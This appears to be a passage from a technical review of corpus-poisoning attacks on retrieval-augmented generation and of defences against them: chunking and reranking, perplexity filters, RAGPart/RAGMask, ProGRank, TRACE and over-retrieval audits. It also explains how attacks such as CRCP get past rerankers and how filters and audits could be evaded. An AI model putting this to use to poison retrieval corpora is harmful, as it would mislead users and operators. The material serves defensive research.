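An attack success rate measures how often the retriever returns an adversarial passage. In a deployed RAG system, the passage usually has to get through other stages before it reaches the language model. The system splits documents into chunks before indexing them. For each query, the retriever picks perhaps 100 chunks, a second model called a reranker reorders them, and the language model reads only the top few. Chunking and reranking can stop an attack by accident, and operators can add defences at every stage.

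### Chunking and reranking

Unlike a dense retriever, a reranker usually reads the query and the passage together and scores how well the passage answers the query. This is too slow for a whole collection, so the reranker scores only the retriever's candidates.

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, ran four attacks on a simple system with only a retriever and a language model, and on a full system that also used chunking and reranking. PoisonedRAG puts the target query into texts that support a false answer and, like RAG Paradox, works without access to the model's weights. Joint-GCG optimises a text against the retriever and the language model together. The fourth, CRCP, is their own. An attack succeeds if the language model gives the attacker's chosen answer. The table shows the percentage success rates with GPT-4o, first for the simple system and then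 for the full one.

| Attack | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.2 → 13.3 | 87.6 → 16.7 | 85.3 → 15.3 |
| RAG Paradox | 90.2 → 15.1 | 85.3 → 15.3 | 89.3 → 15.7 |
| Joint-GCG | 94.3 → 32.2 | 93.8 → 34.8 | 90.1 → 35.8 |
| CRCP | 92.8 → 92.2 | 92.6 → 91.8 | 90.1 → 89.2 |

The three existing attacks lost between 54 and 75 points, while CRCP lost less than one. CRCP optimises a text for both the retriever and the reranker, and tries many ways of splitting it so that each chunk can stand on its own. The attack needs a reranker similar to the target's, or at least access to a reranker's scores.

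The table doesn't separate the effect of chunking from that of reranking, because the full system adds both. To measure chunking alone, Nie and colleagues divide the similarity between a document's best chunk and the query by the similarity between the whole document and the query. With chunks of 128 characters, the median ratio on NQ was about 0.3 for each existing attack and 0.81 for CRCP. With 512 characters, it was about 0.7 for the existing attacks and 0.95 for CRCP. Nie and colleagues estimate that a chunk needs a ratio of about 0.7 to get past the reranker reliably.

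The low ratio for PoisonedRAG is surprising because its texts contain the target query. A nine-word NQ question would normally fit in one 128-character chunk, which should then match the query very well.

It is also unclear how much of the loss comes from reranking. Nie and colleagues call the reranker term the most important part of CRCP. Removing it lowered success on NQ from 92.2% to 55.8%, but in their table, removing the term that keeps each chunk coherent lowered it further, to 43.4%. They describe that second loss as 19 points in the text, although the figures in the table give about 49. These discrepancies are too small to explain the overall drop for the older attacks, but the study doesn't establish which stage causes most of it.

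CRCP did worse with small chunks. When the system encoded each chunk separately, CRCP's success rate was about 80–86% with 128-character chunks and 88–94% with 512-character chunks. Some systems encode the whole document first and then divide its token vectors into chunks, so each chunk's vector also reflects the surrounding text. This lowered CRCP's success rate to about 70–77% with 128-character chunks.

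All four attacks target known queries, and none of the texts came from another domain. Chunking might affect the broad passages of 2023 differently. Zhong and colleagues' passage for basketball questions has about 270 characters, so 512-character chunks would leave it whole, while 128-character chunks would cut it into three. Chunking is a greater risk for passages that carry a message, because a cut can separate the message from the text that gets it retrieved. However, the OpenWebUI test with the Harry Potter passages showed that chunking doesn't always stop them.

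A reranker should be a bigger obstacle to the broad passages, which read as nonsense and answer no question. Fifty of them can fill at most half of a 100-candidate list, so the reranker would always have at least 50 genuine chunks to choose from. But Zhong and colleagues didn't use a reranker, and a neural reranker may have its own weaknesses. Running their passages through one would be an easy way to check.

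### Filtering by likelihood

Operators can also try to remove adversarial passages before indexing them. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and nonsense gets low probabilities. For a passage of $n$ tokens, the average log-likelihood is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

A filter rejects passages whose average token log-probability under a language model falls below a threshold. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the negative of this average and is higher for less predictable text. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20.

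Zhong and colleagues used GPT-2, a small language model, to score ten adversarial passages made for NQ questions and Contriever. The scores separated these passages almost perfectly from Wikipedia passages. But because the sample was so small, even a filter that caught all ten could miss more than a quarter of such passages in general.

GPT-2 assigns an adversarial passage the same likelihood in any collection, but the likelihood of genuine texts varies between collections, so a threshold that works on Wikipedia could reject many genuine texts elsewhere. Stock tickers, part numbers, tables of figures and misspelled posts would probably get low likelihoods. Formulas and code could get high or low ones, since some of their notation is repetitive and some is arbitrary. None of the defence tests described here covers code, tables or formulas.

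Even with a low error rate, the filter could remove far more genuine passages than adversarial ones, because adversarial passages are so rare. If it wrongly rejected 1% of FiQA's 57,638 posts, the operator would lose about 576 genuine posts to remove 50 adversarial ones. The same rate on NQ's collection would remove nearly 27,000 genuine passages.

*RAGPart & RAGMask* offers some evidence on informal posts, reporting GPT-2 perplexities for documents from NQ and FiQA before and after an attack. The "query as poison" attack adds the query itself to the document, and AdvRAGgen is a language model trained to rewrite a document so that the retriever returns it.

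| Document | NQ | FiQA |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 143 | 143 |
| HotFlip against Contriever | 989 | 274 |
| HotFlip against ANCE | 5,726 | 466 |
| HotFlip against GTE Large | 224 | 113 |
| HotFlip against multilingual E5 | 113 | 86 |
| Query as poison | 119 | 100 |
| AdvRAGgen | 74 | 53 |

With a threshold of 500, the filter would catch the average HotFlip document made against Contriever on NQ but miss the average one made on FiQA. The poisoned documents made against E5 are more predictable than the originals, so any threshold that caught them would also reject typical genuine text. The paper nevertheless describes the filter as effective against gradient-based attacks.

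The table gives exactly the same figure for unaltered finance posts and unaltered Wikipedia documents. This may be a coincidence, or one number may have been used for both datasets, so the table doesn't establish whether finance posts are less predictable than Wikipedia. It also gives only single values, and choosing a threshold requires knowing how widely genuine texts vary.

These HotFlip documents are partly ordinary prose and come from a short search of 30 steps. Zhong and colleagues optimised whole passages in a much longer search, so theirs are probably easier to detect. An operator could set a separate threshold for each type of text, but if the threshold for tables were lenient, an attacker could evade detection by making passages look like tables.

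Zhong and colleagues warn that future attackers could produce more natural text, and Ben-Tov and Sharif later found that adaptive attacks could defeat common defences.

### RAGPart and RAGMask

The two defences in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, published in December 2025, use the retriever itself to weaken poisoned documents. RAGPart relies on the observation that parts of a genuine document tend to have vectors similar to that of the whole. It has four steps:

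1. Split each document into $N$ fragments and encode each one separately.
2. Average the vectors of every possible combination of $k$ fragments. With $N = 5$ and $k = 3$, there are ten combinations.
3. Search each of the ten resulting indexes separately.
4. Return the documents that appear most often in the ten lists of results.

Suppose one fragment of a poisoned document scores 2.0 with the query and the other four score 0.2. Combinations that include the poisoned fragment score 0.8, and combinations without it score 0.2. A genuine document whose fragments all score 0.9 then outranks the poisoned document in every index, although the poisoned fragment alone would have outscored the genuine document.

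RAGMask works on search results. It retrieves more documents than the system needs and hides short runs of tokens in each, one at a time. If hiding a run lowers the document's similarity to the query by at least a set amount $\delta$, RAGMask removes those tokens. It then rescores the remaining text and reorders the documents. With $\delta = 0.01$, RAGMask removes a run if hiding it lowers the similarity from 0.80 to 0.70, but not if the similarity falls only to 0.795.

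The next table shows the effect on a HotFlip attack and on ordinary retrieval. The attack columns give the percentage of queries that returned a poisoned document, and the last three columns give the percentage that returned at least one correct document without an attack. RAGPart used five fragments in combinations of three.

| Retriever and dataset | Attack, no defence | Attack, RAGPart | Attack, RAGMask | Correct, no defence | Correct, RAGPart | Correct, RAGMask |
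|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, NQ | 87 | 0 | 7 | 78 | 54 | 69 |
| Contriever, FiQA | 95 | 0 | 1 | 58 | 36 | 41 |
| ANCE, NQ | 61 | 1 | 4 | 55 | 18 | 35 |
| ANCE, FiQA | 78 | 0 | 3 | 33 | 17 | 20 |
| Multilingual E5, NQ | 18 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 76 | 80 |
| Multilingual E5, FiQA | 21 | 1 | 0 | 79 | 60 | 67 |
| GTE Large, NQ | 10 | 0 | 1 | 69 | 49 | 59 |
| GTE Large, FiQA | 20 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 43 | 47 |

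Both defences stop nearly all of the attacks, but they reduce ordinary retrieval success much more than the paper's claim to preserve utility suggests. RAGPart lowers it by 16 to 37 points and RAGMask by 9 to 20. With RAGPart, ANCE finds a correct document for only 18% of NQ queries, a third of its usual rate. Some loss is expected because the sentence that answers a question may be in only one fragment, and hiding that sentence lowers a genuine document's score too.

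The RAGMask columns also use different settings: runs of ten tokens for the attack and single tokens for ordinary retrieval. A separate test on FiQA shows the trade-off at a fixed length of ten tokens. Without a defence, the retriever found a correct document for 74% of queries, and AdvRAGgen succeeded on 95%.

| $\delta$ | Correct document found | AdvRAGgen success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 66 | 7 |
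| 0.05 | 73 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 74 | 49 |

HotFlip's success rates on E5 and GTE Large are low partly because the search was short. In a smaller test on E5, increasing the search from 30 to 100 steps raised the attack's success rate on NQ from 16% to 90%, but both defences still held it to 2% or less.

The experiments include both Wikipedia and finance but don't test transfer between the two. The attackers chose irrelevant documents for each query and altered them so that the retriever would return them for that same query.

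Broad passages from another domain could be harder for RAGPart to stop, because the whole passage is adversarial. The paper's proof of robustness assumes that a combination is harmful only if it contains at least two poisoned fragments. It also requires fewer than half of the combinations to be harmful. With two poisoned fragments out of five, three of the ten combinations are harmful, so this condition holds. It fails with three poisoned fragments, when seven combinations are harmful, and with five, when all ten are.

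The paper argues that an attacker could overcome the averaging only with unusually long vectors, which it considers hard to produce in practice. But adversarial vectors against Contriever can be about five times as long as genuine ones. Even averaged with two fragments that contribute nothing, such a vector would still be longer than a typical genuine one. RAGMask may suit these passages better, since hiding any part of a text that is adversarial throughout should lower its score.

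The defences also differ in how much storage and computation they need. RAGPart multiplies the number of vectors in the index by ten in this setting, but encodes only the query during a search. For every query, RAGMask encodes many altered versions of each candidate, such as 20 for a 200-token document with runs of ten tokens.

### ProGRank

*ProGRank*, from March 2026, leaves the text unchanged and looks for passages whose high scores are fragile. The idea is that an optimised passage may owe its score to a few features that a small disturbance can disrupt. For each query and candidate passage, the defence does the following:

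1. It disturbs the calculation 20 times, by hiding random tokens in the passage and switching off random parts of the encoder.
2. Each time, it calculates how the similarity score would respond to small changes in one small set of the encoder's parameters. The result is a gradient, $g_r$.
3. It compares the 20 gradients and penalises the passage if they disagree.

One of the two penalties measures whether the gradients point in the same direction:

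$$\text{Rep} = \frac{\left\|\frac{1}{R}\sum_r g_r\right\|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\sum_r \|g_r\|^2}}, \qquad P_{\text{rep}} = -\log \text{Rep}$$

Here $R$ is the number of disturbances. Two identical gradients, (1, 0) and (1, 0), give a Rep of 1 and no penalty. The gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 0.71 and a penalty of about 0.35. The other penalty, $P_{\text{dr}}$, measures how far the most deviant gradients lie from the average. The final score is

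$$\tilde{s} = s - w\,(P_{\text{rep}} + P_{\text{dr}})$$

where $s$ is the original cosine similarity. The weight $w$ is larger for passages with high original scores, since only these can reach the top results.

Tests of the ProGRank defence used the PoisonedRAG, Joint-GCG and LIAR-RAG attacks on NQ, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. Without a defence, the language model gave the attacker's answer to between 76% and 91% of the questions, depending on the dataset, as judged by another model. With ProGRank, the rate was 0% on all three datasets. When the attackers adapted their texts to ProGRank, the rate rose to between 1.6% and 3.4%.

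The effect on answer quality with no attack was mixed. On HotpotQA, word overlap with the correct answer fell by almost a third, from 0.440 to 0.304. On MS MARCO, it fell from 0.235 to 0.202. On NQ, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 17.5% to 22.5%, but the standard deviation was over ten points, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. These figures cover only the final answers, so how often the retriever still finds the right passages would need to be measured separately.

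The test was also small, with 100 queries per dataset and a separate pool for each query of 50 genuine passages plus the poisoned ones. On NQ and MS MARCO, a poisoned passage remained in the top 50 for about 30% of queries. For the other 70%, ProGRank must have ranked every poisoned passage below every genuine one. That is a strong result, but a collection of millions would contain much closer competitors. Answering a query took 4.7 seconds on average.

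The attackers wrote each text for a known query in the same dataset, so this wasn't a test of cross-domain transfer either. Zhong and colleagues' passages for Contriever might fail before the penalties apply, because they depend on vector length and ProGRank starts from cosine similarity, which ignores it. A fairer test would use passages that transfer through vector direction alone, such as those Su and colleagues made for ANCE. These passages have to match thousands of queries, and nobody has measured whether their scores are as fragile as those of a text written for one query.

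### Checking what the language model relies on

A poisoned passage that passes the reranker may still have no effect on the language model's answer, or the operator may detect its influence. TRACE, the method presented in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses gradients to find words that strongly influence the model's answer and recur across several retrieved documents. It then repeats the check with each suspicious word as the supposed answer.

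In a balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of poisoned result sets and raised a false alarm for 13% of clean ones. Genuine documents can also agree on an answer, and the false alarm rate was 39% for 17 questions where at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer.

Chen and colleagues tested TRACE only against PoisonedRAG, which, for each question, adds five documents that give the same false answer. TRACE would probably miss a single broad passage, because it detects an attack only when the same influential words appear in several documents. It might catch a set of broad passages with the same message, but only if several of them reach the language model together.

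### Auditing for over-retrieved passages

The retriever returns broad passages for many unrelated queries, and this pattern is hard to conceal. An operator could run a varied sample of queries, count how often each passage appears in the top 20, and inspect those with the highest counts.

Suppose the operator of FiQA's collection runs 10,000 finance queries and retrieves 20 passages for each. The average passage then appears about 3.5 times in the 200,000 results. If 50 adversarial passages appear in the results for 94.1% of the queries, as they did on Contriever, they must appear at least 9,410 times in total, or about 188 times each on average. That is more than 50 times the average for the collection.

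Some genuine passages also appear unusually often, so the count alone isn't enough. For example, a general introduction to mortgages may be relevant to hundreds of searches. The operator would also have to check whether the queries have anything in common, or whether another search method returns the passage for them. BM25 would be a good choice because it returned none of the 2023 passages. A second dense retriever could also work because adversarial passages seldom transfer between models.

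The operator can run the audit before a passage enters the index. If the operator stores the vectors of 10,000 past queries and the score of the 20th result for each, checking a new passage takes one encoding and 10,000 inner products. The check doesn't depend on the domain in which the passage was optimised, so it is well suited to attacks from other domains.

It would be much less useful against an attack on one topic. Each of Ben-Tov and Sharif's topics appears in about 0.06% of MS MARCO queries, so a general sample of 10,000 queries would contain only about six on that topic. An attacker could also spread a broad attack over more passages. If the attacker used 500 passages instead of 50, each would need to appear only about 19 times to achieve the same overall success rate, and many genuine passages might appear as often.

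This audit is still only a proposal, since none of the work described here has tested it on adversarial passages. The closest study, *With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026), addresses the opposite problem of entries that retrievers usually miss. It identified them by measuring how often retrievers find Wikipedia entries for related queries. For Contriever, the average entry reached the top 50 of 800 candidates for only about 11% of its related queries.

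Taghavi and colleagues also trained small models to predict this rate from an entry's vector alone. Across eight retrievers, the predictions correlated with the measured rates at 0.64 to 0.78. A similar model might flag passages that a retriever would return too often, without running any queries. But the researchers trained theirs on ordinary encyclopedia text, and an adversarial vector may be so unlike those examples that the prediction would be unreliable. Inserting the 2023 passages into several BEIR collections and auditing each one would test both approaches and show how many genuine passages they flag by mistake.
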